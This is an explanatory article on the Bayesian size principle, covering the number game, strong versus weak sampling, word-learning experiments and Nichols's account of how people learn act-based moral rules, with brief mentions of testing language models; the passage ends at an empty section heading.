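# The size principle: do language models narrow a new norm as examples accumulate?

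## What is the size principle, and when does it make a rule narrower?

The size principle is a result in the Bayesian theory of learning, which treats learning as revising probabilities based on evidence. It applies when a learner sees a few examples of an unknown rule and has to decide which other cases the rule covers. If the examples are drawn at random from the cases the rule covers, each example that fits supports a rule with few cases more strongly than a rule with many, and this advantage multiplies as examples accumulate. Psychologists use the principle to model how people learn number concepts and word meanings, and some philosophers and psychologists use it to explain how people interpret a new moral rule. It also bears on language models, which often have to infer a rule from a few examples in a prompt.

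The standard illustration is the number game, which opens Tenenbaum's (1999) MIT doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. The learner sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. If it accepts 16, the rule might be even numbers, powers of two, square numbers or numbers ending in 6. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, adds "97 and 16", which the evidence doesn't rule out either. If the program also accepts 8, 2 and 64, most people settle on powers of two. But "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32" are also consistent with all four numbers, so logic alone doesn't determine whether 24 belongs.

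### Scoring the candidate rules

The theory treats a candidate rule, or hypothesis *h*, as the set of cases it covers. Its size, |*h*|, is the number of those cases. Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers and seven powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses seven for the powers of two, but some textbook versions leave out 1 and get six.

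The learner starts with a prior, p(h), which is how probable each hypothesis seems before any examples arrive. The likelihood, p(X | h), is how probable the observed examples X would be if h were the true rule. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the examples:

p(h | X) = p(X | h) · p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) · p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses h′ and only makes the posteriors add up to 1. The size principle sits in the likelihood. A process that picks at random among the |h| cases of the true rule picks any particular one with probability 1/|h|. If it makes n picks independently, and may pick the same case twice, the probabilities multiply:

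p(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h contains all n examples, and 0 otherwise

The learner usually wants to know whether the rule covers a new case y, such as 24. In the theory, the learner judges this by hypothesis averaging, which means adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain y.

p(y fits | X) = Σ p(h | X), over every h that contains y

A single example can leave probability spread over many rules. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game* is an interactive version of Tenenbaum's model with 34 mathematical rules and 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers. Given only the example 16, it assigns 0.33 to powers of four, 0.16 to powers of two, 0.10 each to squares and numbers ending in 6, 0.08 to multiples of eight, 0.04 to multiples of four and 0.02 to even numbers. The probability that 24 also fits the rule is 0.22. About 0.14 of that comes from multiples of eight, multiples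 of four and even numbers, and the rest comes from the many intervals that include both 16 and 24, each with a tiny weight.

Suppose the rule is either powers of two or even numbers, with equal priors. The chance of drawing 16 is 1 in 7 if the rule is powers of two and 1 in 50 if it is even numbers, so the likelihood ratio is 50/7, or about 7 to 1 in favour of the smaller rule. Each further power of two multiplies the ratio by 50/7 again, and after 16, 8, 2 and 64 it is about 2,600 to 1. (Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a tutorial summary of the thesis, gets almost 5,000 to 1 for the same four numbers because he counts six powers of two.) Four powers of two in a row would be unlikely if the program accepted every even number, and Murphy calls this a suspicious coincidence.

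The number 24 is even but not a power of two, so the probability that the rule includes it equals the posterior probability of "even numbers". With equal priors, this falls from 0.5 to 0.12 after the example 16. If the learner instead starts out thinking "even numbers" is ten times as probable as "powers of two", perhaps because evenness is more familiar, the likelihoods stay the same but the narrowing takes more examples.

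| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio, powers of two to even numbers | Probability that 24 fits, equal priors | Probability that 24 fits, prior 10 to 1 for even numbers | Cases the learner expects the rule to cover, prior 10 to 1 for even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 46 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 32 |
| 16, 8 | 51 | 0.019 | 0.16 | 14 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 364 | 0.0027 | 0.027 | 8.1 |
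| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 2,603 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 7.2 |

After one example the learner with the lopsided prior still thinks it more likely than not that 24 fits. After two that learner has changed sides. The general relation for any two rules that both fit is

posterior odds = prior odds × (size of the broad rule / size of the narrow rule)ⁿ

where the odds are those of the narrow rule against the broad one. The prior enters once, while the size ratio enters n times. A prior of 10 to 1 against powers of two therefore costs a little more than one example to overcome, and a prior of a million to one costs eight.

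That speed depends on the gap in size between the rules, which is unusually wide here. By contrast, the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no tidy mathematical rule. Tenenbaum points out in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that the leading candidates are then overlapping intervals such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24. These have 8 and 10 members, so each example favours the smaller by only 1.25 to 1, and four examples by about 2.4 to 1. If the prior favoured the larger interval by 10 to 1, the smaller would need eleven examples to overtake it. The posterior stays spread over many similar intervals, and the learner's acceptance of new numbers falls gradually with distance from the examples instead of stopping at an edge. The size principle applies in both cases, but it produces what looks like the sudden discovery of a rule only when one consistent rule is much smaller than the next.

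### Where the examples come from

The formula 1/|h|ⁿ holds under strong sampling, where the source draws the examples from cases that fit the true rule. Under weak sampling, the source instead picks numbers without regard to the rule and then labels each one as fitting or not.

Suppose, under weak sampling, that the source picks any number from 1 to 100 with equal chance and then labels it as fitting the rule or not. The probability that it picks 16 is 1/100 whatever the rule is, and the probability that it then labels 16 as fitting is 1 if the rule contains 16 and 0 if it does not. After n examples, every hypothesis that contains them all has the same likelihood, 1/100ⁿ. This common factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so the odds between any two surviving hypotheses stay what they were in the prior. The learner in the table who began at 10 to 1 for even numbers would give 24 a 0.91 probability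 of fitting the rule after one example, four, or four hundred. Four powers of two in a row would still be surprising, but under weak sampling Murphy attributes the surprise to the random number generator, not to the labelling program.

In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee gave participants two stories that illustrate the difference. In both, a traveller wants to know which fruits in a strange country are good to eat. In one, a helpful local guide gives the traveller delicious fruit. Because the guide chooses among the good fruit, the absence of large yellow ones is informative if all the gifts are small and red. In the other, the traveller gathers fruit more or less at random and tastes it. If all the fruit gathered so far is small and red, that may only reflect what grows by the path. Similarly, when an experimenter chooses the temperatures at which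 to test whether a bacterium survives, the lack of data at other temperatures reflects that choice and carries no information about the bacterium.

A learner does not have to choose between the two assumptions outright. Navarro and colleagues introduce a parameter θ, the probability that any given example really came from the rule's own cases. The likelihood of one consistent example, with 100 possible cases, becomes

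(1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h|

which is weak sampling at θ = 0 and strong sampling at θ = 1. Their motive is that real examples are often stale, copied from one another or otherwise less informative than independent draws: someone who has drunk the same brand of beer twice has not learned twice as much about the strength of beer. Even a small θ goes a long way when the sizes differ this much. At θ = 1/3 each power of two favours the smaller rule by about 4 to 1, which makes some 275 to 1 after four examples. At θ = 1/10 the figure after four examples is still 20 to 1. A sceptical learner narrows more slowly than a trusting one, but only a learner who gives no credit at all to strong sampling fails to narrow.

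These sampling assumptions can be wrong. A learner who assumes strong sampling when the examples came from a haphazard or biased source will narrow the rule with great confidence and may well be mistaken, since the narrow range of examples then comes from the source rather than the rule.

### Other reasons for a narrow answer

Plenty of learners give narrow answers without following the size principle, and telling them apart matters for any experiment on people or machines.

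If the program rejects 24, that eliminates the rule "even numbers", whatever the sizes of the hypotheses. Accepted examples can also eliminate rules. In the Gureckis Lab model, the three leading mathematical rules after 16, apart from powers of two, are powers of four, squares and numbers ending in 6, and 8 eliminates all of them. Adding 2 also eliminates multiples of eight and multiples of four, both of which contain 24. So part of the fall in the probability of 24 between one example and four is due to elimination, and a weak-sampling learner would show that part too. But examples that fit a narrow rule can never eliminate a broader rule that wholly contains it. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, no further multiple of ten can contradict "multiples of five". If a learner still shifts towards "multiples of ten" as more of them arrive, elimination does not explain the shift.

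A rule can also survive an example that doesn't fit it. Ellis uses a likelihood with a noise term ε, under which the source occasionally produces a number at random from the whole range, so a mismatch makes a rule less probable without eliminating it. With ε at 5 percent, a learner who has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 and then sees 24 would still favour powers of two over even numbers by about 60 to 1, and would treat 24 as noise.

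A preference for simple or natural rules is harder to separate from the size principle, because it works through the prior and often favors the same rule. But the two can favor different rules. "Powers of two except 32" has six members, and after 16, 8, 2 and 64 its likelihood is almost twice that of "powers of two", so size alone favors it. People ignore it, which the theory explains by giving such a contrived rule a very low prior. Enough examples could outweigh that prior. After thirty draws without a 32, the likelihood ratio would be about 100 to 1 in favor of the contrived rule, and a sensible learner might begin to wonder whether 32 is excluded.

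In other problems the prior favours the narrow rule from the start, and then you cannot tell from a single set of answers which mechanism produced it. Suppose one learner assumes strong sampling and has equal priors, while another assumes weak sampling but starts out thinking powers of two about seven times as probable as even numbers. After the example 16, both put the probability of 24 at 0.12. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the weak-sampling learner still puts it at 0.12, while the strong-sampling learner puts it at about 1 in 2,600. Navarro and colleagues show that the same holds generally for intervals on a line, where a prior that favours small regions and a stronger sampling assumption have nearly the same effect on any single generalization curve. With a suitable prior, a weak-sampling learner can reproduce the shape of that curve, but not the way it tightens as examples are added within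 the same range.

A learner that judges new numbers by their similarity to the examples can also look as if it has found a narrow rule. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, it will rate 4 and 32 highly and 87 poorly, much like someone who has found the rule. Tenenbaum builds a version of this learner, called SIM, by replacing 1/|h|ⁿ with 1 for every consistent hypothesis, so that a new number scores according to how many features it shares with all the examples. This is equivalent to weak sampling. Murphy gives the example of a learner with three equally weighted surviving hypotheses (powers of two, even numbers, all numbers below 100). The number 88 scores 2/3 because it belongs to two of the three, and 87 scores 1/3 because it belongs to one. A hundred more powers of two would not change either score. Psychological models that compare new items with stored examples can even predict the opposite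 of the size principle. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) observe in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that, all else being equal, the leading models of categorization predict that a new item becomes more likely to count as a member as the category gains examples, whereas models built on the size principle predict that it becomes less likely.

### Why the number of examples matters

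The size principle therefore shows up as a change in the learner's answers as n grows. How narrow the answers are at any one n is poor evidence for or against it. For example, the learner in the table with a 10 to 1 prior for even numbers follows the size principle exactly, yet after one example it expects the rule to cover 32 numbers out of 100.

A learner that always adopts the smallest rule that fits, an old algorithm that Tenenbaum labels MIN, never narrows its rule. Choosing among mathematical rules, it answers "powers of four" after seeing only 16, then has to switch to "powers of two" when it sees 8. As Murphy notes, each new example can only make it keep its current rule or adopt a broader one. MIN scores hypotheses by the likelihood that contains the size principle, but it starts with the narrowest rule and keeps no broader hypothesis. To narrow, a learner must not yet have ruled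 out the broad rule, either because it averages over hypotheses or because its prior initially favours that rule.

This gives a fairly strict recipe for a test. The added examples should all fit the same narrow rule, and they should not rule out any hypothesis that the earlier examples allowed. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, adding 4 meets this condition for the rules discussed here, because 4 fits even numbers, "powers of two except 32" and any interval that already stretches from 2 to 64. Adding 32 does not, because it rules out "powers of two except 32". The measure should be the learner's acceptance of cases that only the broader rule covers, such as 24, and that acceptance has to start high enough to have room to fall. A learner who already rejects 24 after one example may be following the size principle or may simply prefer narrow rules, and more examples will not show which. Padmanabhan and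 colleagues test language models on the same idea, by checking whether a model's answers fit the smallest consistent hypothesis better as the number of examples rises.

### A norm as a set of cases

The size principle applies to norms as well as to numbers. A norm sorts situations into those that violate it and those that do not, so it is a hypothesis whose size is the number of situations it forbids. For example, a new laboratory worker might learn by example that there is some rule about taps. Every violation that a colleague describes involves a person who turned on a tap and left it running. The rule might forbid exactly that, or it might also forbid walking past a running tap that someone else left on. The narrow rule is what philosophers call act-based, and it covers fewer cases than a rule against the outcome itself. If the two sorts of situation are equally common, the broad rule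 is twice the size of the narrow one, and five such examples drawn at random from the violations favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1.

How the colleague chose her examples also matters. If she picked them from among all the violations, it would be a suspicious coincidence under the broad rule that none involved a passer-by. If she only commented on what happened in front of her that week, and nobody walked past a running tap, the absence of passers-by is uninformative. A norm's size is harder to measure than a set's size in the number game. The even numbers up to 100 are easy to count, but there is no agreed list of the ways to leave a tap running or walk past one. The size of a norm depends on how the learner divides the world into cases, so learners who divide it differently will narrow the rule at different rates from the same examples.

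## Do people narrow a concept as examples accumulate?

To test his Bayesian model of how people play the number game, Tenenbaum ran the game with eight participants. On each trial they saw either one or four numbers that the program accepted, then rated the probability that it would accept each of 30 test numbers. The single-example trials came first so that rules suggested by the longer lists would not influence them. After seeing only 16, people gave most test numbers fairly similar ratings. They slightly preferred numbers that share arithmetic properties with 16 (they rated 8 above 9 or 6) and numbers close to it (17 above 87). Ratings after 60 followed the same pattern, with 50 rated above 51 and 63 above 43.

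People's ratings changed greatly after four examples. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and all other test numbers near 0. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same with multiples of ten. When the four numbers were close together but shared no rule, as with 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings instead fell with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond the ends of the range.

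The full Bayesian model fitted the average ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. SIM, the version without the size principle, reached 0.74. It matched the ratings after one example but did not narrow the concept as more examples were added. MIN, which always takes the smallest rule, reached 0.47 because it was far too narrow after one example.

People narrowed the concept after seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30 partly because those examples ruled out other concepts. The examples don't rule out multiples of five, though, and under the size principle they favour multiples of ten over multiples of five by only 16 to 1. People chose multiples of ten, as the size principle predicts, but if they already had a strong enough preference for round numbers, elimination alone could have produced the same result. The experiment supports the size principle but doesn't settle the question,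 because it had only eight participants and tested nothing between one example and four.

### A larger record of the same game

Researchers who compare language models with people mostly use a bigger dataset, published by Bigelow and Piantadosi in 2016. Its 606 participants gave yes-or-no answers about 255 sets of one to four numbers, and the queries for each set covered every number from 1 to 100. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, each pairing of a set with a query received an average of 12 judgments, which makes roughly 300,000 in total. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) report in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* that the sets come from 79 underlying concepts, which Bigelow and Piantadosi built by applying functions such as 2ⁿ + 1 to basic categories such as even numbers, squares and primes.

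The answers look much like Tenenbaum's. After one example, people say yes most often to numbers near it and to numbers that share a rule with it, such as the multiples of five. After 93, 43, 83 and 53, the majority answers match "numbers ending in 3" far better than "odd numbers". Both rules fit all four examples, but the first has 10 members and the second has 50, so the size principle favors the first by a likelihood ratio of 625 to 1.

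The dataset is a weaker test of narrowing than its size suggests. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the sets do not grow one number at a time, so comparing sets of two with sets of four also means comparing different concepts. An acceptance rate of 50 percent could mean that a dozen people were all unsure, or that six were certain of one rule and six of another. Bazigaran and Sohn also found that a Bayesian model fits these judgments nearly as well without the size principle. The dataset is a good record of what people answer, but to learn why they answer that way, it helps to look at experiments in which only the number of examples changes.

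### One dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) tested this with nouns in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Suppose someone points at a dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word might mean dalmatian, dog or animal. If the speaker then calls two more dalmatians feps, all three meanings are still possible.

In their first experiment, 22 university students helped Mr. Frog, a puppet who speaks another language, find the objects he wanted. In each trial, the students saw one or three photographs with a made-up name, then clicked on every object in a fixed array of 24 that they thought had the same name. In the dalmatian trials, the array held two more dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Parallel trials used green peppers and yellow trucks. Psychologists call "dog" and "pepper" basic-level categories, the middle level at which people usually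 name things.

After one example, the students chose 96 percent of the objects of the same narrow kind (the dalmatians), 76 percent of the basic-level matches (the other dogs) and 9 percent of the wider matches (the other animals). After three dalmatians, those figures were 95, 16 and 1 percent. Varied examples broadened their choices. After three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91 percent of the other dogs, and after a dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they chose 87 percent of the other animals. The extra examples moved the answers towards the smallest natural category that contained all the examples, which was broader when the examples varied.

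If we read 76 percent as the probability that the word covers all dogs, two further dalmatians moved the odds from about 3 to 1 in favour to about 5 to 1 against, at 16 percent. That is a change by a factor of 17, so each further dalmatian counted about four times as strongly for "dalmatians" as for "dogs". Dogs outnumbered dalmatians by only two to one in the array, and a strict strong-sampling learner using that ratio would still have chosen about 44 percent of the other dogs. Dalmatians are far fewer than a quarter of all dogs in the world, so a learner who thought about real dogs would have moved much further than the students did. By this rough arithmetic on group averages, the students fell somewhere between the two learners.

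Three- and four-year-olds showed the same pattern with toys. Thirty-six children chose freely from the array. Those who had seen one example picked 31 percent of the basic-level matches, while those who had seen three of the same narrow kind picked 13 percent. Xu and Tenenbaum then ran another 36 children with two changes. The experimenter asked "Is this a fep?" about each of ten objects, which made it harder for children to stop after picking a couple of toys. She also named the single example three times, so that both groups heard the word equally often. This time the one-example group picked 40 percent and the three-example group 6 percent. If children were only strengthening a link between a sound and a look, hearing one pepper named three times should have narrowed their choices about as much as hearing three peppers named once each.

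### A dispute over how the examples appear

Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the three examples side by side. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that this arrangement alone could lead to narrow answers, because people compare nearly identical objects that sit next to each other, then notice and remember the details the objects share. Outside a laboratory, a learner usually sees the dalmatians one at a time, days apart.

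They repeated the experiment with 58 adults and found the same narrowing when the examples appeared side by side. But when they showed the three pictures one after another, each for a second, the effect reversed, and people chose more of the basic-level matches after three examples than after one. A third experiment showed the pictures in sequence at a single spot on the screen and raised the number of examples from three to six. On the Bayesian account, this should have narrowed the answers further, but people still generalized broadly.

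The table gives the share of basic-level matches that people chose, after one example and after several examples of the same narrow kind.

| Experiment | How the examples appeared | Which trials came first | After one | After several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | side by side | one example | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children, free choice | toys, named in turn | separate groups | 31% | 13% |
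| Xu and Tenenbaum, children, yes or no | toys, named in turn | separate groups | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, experiment 1 | side by side | either, at random | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, supplement 1 | side by side | three examples | 25% | 17% |
| Spencer and colleagues, supplement 2 | side by side | three examples | 16% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, experiment 2 | in sequence | three examples | 31% | 53% |
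| Spencer and colleagues, experiment 3 | in sequence, one spot | three examples | 40% | 52% |

In both sequential experiments, Spencer and colleagues also changed the trial order, putting the trials with several examples before the trials with one. They ran the two supplementary experiments to check whether this order caused problems, and concluded that it did not. But when the three-example trials came first, people chose only 25 and 16 percent of the basic-level matches after a single example, which left little room for narrowing to show.

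Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, tested the two changes separately. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each, ten of them preregistered, and varied the timing of the examples, the order of the trials, how the trials were grouped into blocks, and whether the one-example and three-example trials used the same made-up word. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two conditions in units of standard deviation, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Two close copies of the original experiment gave 1.27 and 1.20. Showing the examples in sequence did not reduce the effect when the single-example trials came first (1.43, 1.24 and 1.27). When the three-example trials came first, the effect was close to zero for examples shown side by side (0.02, −0.02 and −0.04) and negative for examples shown in sequence (−0.43, −0.30 and −0.18). Of these values,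 only −0.43 was clearly different from zero, and it came from an exact copy of Spencer's method. In an analysis that pooled these experiments with the older ones, trial order was the only one of the four factors that reliably predicted the size of the effect.

So the timing explanation does not hold up well, but the order effect still needs explaining. Lewis and Frank think that people who have just seen three dalmatians with a name still have them in mind when they see a lone dalmatian, and do not treat it as the only example. The size principle predicts this when the word is the same, since the lone dalmatian is then a fourth example of a fep. But a learner who strictly followed the principle would start afresh with a new word, and people did not. They seem to have carried over an expectation that Mr. Frog's words are narrow.

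Showing the single example first is arguably no more neutral. A participant who has just answered "dogs" for one dalmatian and now sees three may conclude that the experimenter wants a different answer. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the experiments with children. Each child saw either single examples or sets of three, and those who saw three still generalized more narrowly. The samples were fairly small, though, with 36 children in each experiment split between two groups.

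### Who picked the examples

One way to test the strong-sampling assumption directly is to keep the examples fixed and change who chose them. The tutorial *Sampling assumptions* describes a second 2007 study by the same two researchers that did this. Learners saw three blue circles with lines, all called wugs. In one version, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher picked one, and a child who probably did not know the word picked the other two. The question was whether learners would apply "wug" only to the blue circles or to any circle with lines.

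Suppose the blue circles are a quarter of the lined circles. If a knowledgeable teacher draws three blue circles at random, they favour the narrow meaning by 64 to 1. If the teacher picks only the first and the child picks the other two, the ratio is 4 to 1. Only the teacher's pick is then evidence about the concept's size, because the child may have chosen two more blue circles simply to match the first. Learners generalized more narrowly when the teacher chose all three.

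Two years before their work on trial order, Lewis and Frank tried to reproduce this result in five experiments, four online and one in person. The pooled results confirmed that people generalize more narrowly from a knowledgeable teacher's examples, but the effect was smaller than in the original. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, reported that even infants take account of how someone drew a sample. A helpful teacher does not draw examples at random, which complicates the interpretation. She may pick three blue circles because she wants to convey "blue", and a learner who infers her intention will narrow the concept for a reason similar, but not identical, to the size principle.

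Most learners have no such clear account of where their examples came from. Navarro, Dry and Lee used their mixing parameter θ to study how people generalize along a single dimension. Most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the balance varied widely between individuals and shifted with the structure of the examples. A group average can therefore hide some people who narrow sharply and others who hardly narrow at all. Spencer and colleagues' results show similar variation in word learning. In their first experiment, people chose 48 percent of the basic-level matches after one example, but this average mostly reflected disagreement between people. The standard deviation was 40 points, close to the maximum of about 50 that would occur if half the participants accepted every match and half accepted none.

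### How far the effect reaches

Adults learning nouns narrow the meaning substantially after only two extra examples. The effect size (d) was above 1 in all six of Lewis and Frank's experiments that presented the single examples first. But nouns are a favourable case, because the candidate meanings are few and differ a lot in size. Tenenbaum also tested people on concepts that correspond to rectangles in a space of continuous features. The rectangles consistent with the examples differ little in size, like the overlapping intervals in the number game, and people needed about 50 examples to converge on the smallest one, as his model predicts.

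The evidence on children is less clear. Jenkins et al. (2015) tested the Bayesian model's prediction that children who know more about categories should narrow more after several examples of the same kind. In two experiments, the more knowledgeable children generalized more broadly than both the less knowledgeable children and the adults, so narrowing followed a U-shaped trend as knowledge grew. The model could not reproduce this pattern, even with inputs built from the children's own similarity judgments. Jenkins et al. suggest that the account may need to include what children know about the structure of words, as well as about categories such as dogs and peppers.

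## Why do people take a new moral rule to forbid acts rather than outcomes?

Adults rarely explain how far a moral rule reaches, just as they rarely define "dog" for a toddler. A parent who says "keep your promises" doesn't specify whether the child must also stop other people from breaking theirs. Yet people settle on the fairly definite view that rules about promises and theft govern what each person does, not what they let others do. They also generally judge doing harm to be worse than allowing it.

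Someone who followed an outcome-based rule about promises would try to minimize the total number of broken promises, and would break one of her own if that stopped five friends from breaking theirs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) call this kind of rule consequence-based. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, they set out to explain why people draw distinctions such as the one between forbidding acts and forbidding outcomes.

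Many psychologists had attributed the distinctions to emotion, and much of the debate concerned dilemmas about a train that is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to divert the train so that it kills one person instead, but not to push a stranger in front of it. On the emotional view, people judge the cases differently because pushing someone is more upsetting than diverting a train. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, made both cases as unemotional as possible and still found a similar difference in two experiments. In a third, people distinguished between whether an action breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. That suggests people consult a rule, but it doesn't show where the rule came from. The dilemmas also don't isolate the distinction between doing and allowing, because diverting the train and pushing the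 stranger are both actions.

Philosophers such as John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer offer the main rival to the emotional explanation. Borrowing from Chomsky's theory of language, they argue that children have an innate moral grammar that shapes the rules they acquire. Their central argument is that children hear too little to learn the fine distinctions people end up making about duties to rescue, unreasonable risks, and intended versus foreseen harm, which hardly anyone teaches them. Nichols and colleagues reply that a child who weighs the evidence properly can learn a lot from it, even when it is scant and fits more than one rule.

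### One rule inside another

They argue that a child learning a rule has to work out whether it forbids only producing an outcome (an act-based rule) or also letting it happen (an outcome-based rule). Every case that breaks the act-based rule also breaks the outcome-based one, but not the other way round. Nearly all the violations the child hears about are things somebody did, and these fit both rules. Because the act-based rule covers fewer cases, by the size principle each of these examples is evidence for it over the outcome-based rule.

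In the example of the running laboratory tap, suppose there are 100 situations in which someone turns on a tap and leaves it running, and another 100 in which someone walks past a tap that a colleague left on. The outcome-based rule covers both kinds of situation and the act-based rule covers only the first. The outcome-based rule is therefore twice as large, and each example of a culprit doubles the odds in favor of the act-based rule. The table starts from equal priors. Its last two columns use four passers-by for every culprit, which makes the outcome-based rule five times as large as the act-based rule.

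| Culprits seen | Odds for the act-based rule, size ratio 2 | Probability that a passer-by breaks the rule, size ratio 2 | Odds for the act-based rule, size ratio 5 | Probability that a passer-by breaks the rule, size ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 5 to 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.20 | 25 to 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.11 | 125 to 1 | 0.008 |
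| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.03 | 3,125 to 1 | 0.0003 |

With a ratio of 2, one example justifies only a mild preference, and the learner should still think there's a one in three chance that the passer-by has done something wrong. After five examples, the learner should be nearly certain that the passer-by hasn't. With a ratio of 5, the learner needs far fewer examples to be that certain. That ratio is plausible, since several people may walk past a tap that one person leaves running.

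The size gap matters just as much in the dice example that *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) uses to explain the argument. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have produced this result, but the twelve rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by about 460 to 1, and over a seven-sided one by only about 6 to 1. Similarly, a child would need many examples to tell an act-based rule from one that was barely wider.

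In *Rational Rules* (2021), a book-length version of the account, Nichols applies the same reasoning to the difference between intending a bad outcome and merely foreseeing it. In May's example, a child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry. Of the possible rules, one against making people cry on purpose covers the fewest cases, one against knowingly making them cry covers more, and one that also forbids standing by while someone cries covers the most.

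A learner can weigh all three rules at once, which is called hypothesis averaging. Suppose the rules cover 10, 20 and 40 cases and have equal priors. After one example of deliberate cruelty, their probabilities are 57, 29 and 14 percent. The two broader rules both forbid what the child who set off the alarm did, so the learner gives a 43 percent chance that this child broke the rule, and a 14 percent chance that a bystander did. After four examples of deliberate cruelty, these chances fall to 6 percent and 0.4 percent. The learner ends up treating intended, foreseen and allowed harm differently, although nobody mentioned the distinctions.

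Nichols concludes from this that children could acquire these distinctions with general-purpose learning, the same kind they use to learn what "dog" means, so there is no need for a specifically moral grammar. He also concludes that drawing the distinctions is rational, because the learner is following the evidence. That doesn't make the rules morally right, since a perfectly rational child will learn the wrong rules if the adults condemn the wrong things.

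May suggests that if the learning is general-purpose, engineers might use the same mechanisms to give AI systems moral competence, and that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this might count as evidence against Nichols. The evidence would be fairly indirect, because a system could fail by not weighing the sizes of rules at all, and its failure would then reveal little about children, who might weigh them.

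### What children hear

The argument works only if the violations children hear about are overwhelmingly acts. According to May, Nichols relies on ordinary experience and a corpus of recorded conversations with children, which suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites a similar analysis of conversations between parents and children by Wright and Bartsch (2008). Parents seldom gave young children explicit instruction about moral rules, and when they did, it was mostly "no!" or "don't!".

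A "don't!" of this kind usually interrupts something the child is doing. It doesn't specify the rule's boundary, so it fits both an act-based and an outcome-based rule. A complaint about an omission, such as "you should have stopped him", would rule out the narrower, act-based reading. The recordings support the premise to the extent that such complaints are rare in them. They can't show how children use the evidence, and the argument also depends on the complaints being roughly a random draw from the rule's violations, as strong sampling requires.

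Nichols thinks children learn moral rules more by being told them than through reward and punishment. On his view, a child learns to respect her elders because her parents can tell her the rule, not the way a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of a cage. May accepts this for the basic rule but doubts that telling is enough to teach the exceptions. Parents say "don't lie" but seldom explain white lies. Children plausibly learn that white lies are acceptable by noticing that such lies go unpunished and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

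The account also allows for broader rules. On Nichols's view, a child who regularly heard adults condemn people for leaving dishes unwashed or debts unpaid should learn rules that cover omissions, because she would have good evidence for them.

### Teaching people a new rule

If people learn in this way, the choice of examples should affect how broadly they read an unfamiliar rule. Nichols and colleagues tested this with invented rules, and the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the form of their experiments. Participants learned each rule from examples of violations, in which someone's action caused a particular outcome. When they judged new cases, they counted other cases of that action causing the outcome as violations, but not cases in which someone failed to do something that would have prevented it. They applied the rule to omissions only when the training violations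 included omissions.

In the laboratory example, someone who has heard about people leaving taps on blames the passer-by only if they have also heard a colleague condemn a passer-by.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred an act-based rule from a single violation, in which an agent intentionally caused the outcome.

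People extend the rule once they see omissions condemned, which counts against the idea that they can only think of rules as act-based. But this doesn't specifically support the size principle, because a condemned omission rules out the act-based rule for any learner who accepts the example as correct. A weak-sampling learner, who ignores the sizes of rules, would switch to the broader rule just as quickly.

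A learner who allows for mistakes would be slower to give up the act-based rule. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations in the laboratory and one condemnation in twenty is random, as when a colleague snaps at the wrong person. A single passer-by condemned for an omission then favours the outcome-based rule by 96 to 1. Outweighing that would take seven condemned culprits, each favouring the act-based rule by 2 to 1. On this account, a child could hear six complaints about acts, then one about an omission, and reasonably conclude that the rule covers omissions too.

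The one-violation finding is the harder of the two to explain by the size principle. With equal priors and a size ratio of 2, a single example should leave the learner only 67 percent sure that the rule is act-based. To be 90 percent sure, the learner would need either a size ratio of 9 or, with the ratio still at 2, prior odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of act-based rules. Either is possible, but people who already exclude omissions after one example have little room left to narrow the rule. The 2016 results are therefore consistent with the account but don't isolate the effect of the size principle. Ayars and Nichols later argued that people come to the task with an overhypothesis, an expectation that new rules will be act-based.

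### Whom the rule binds

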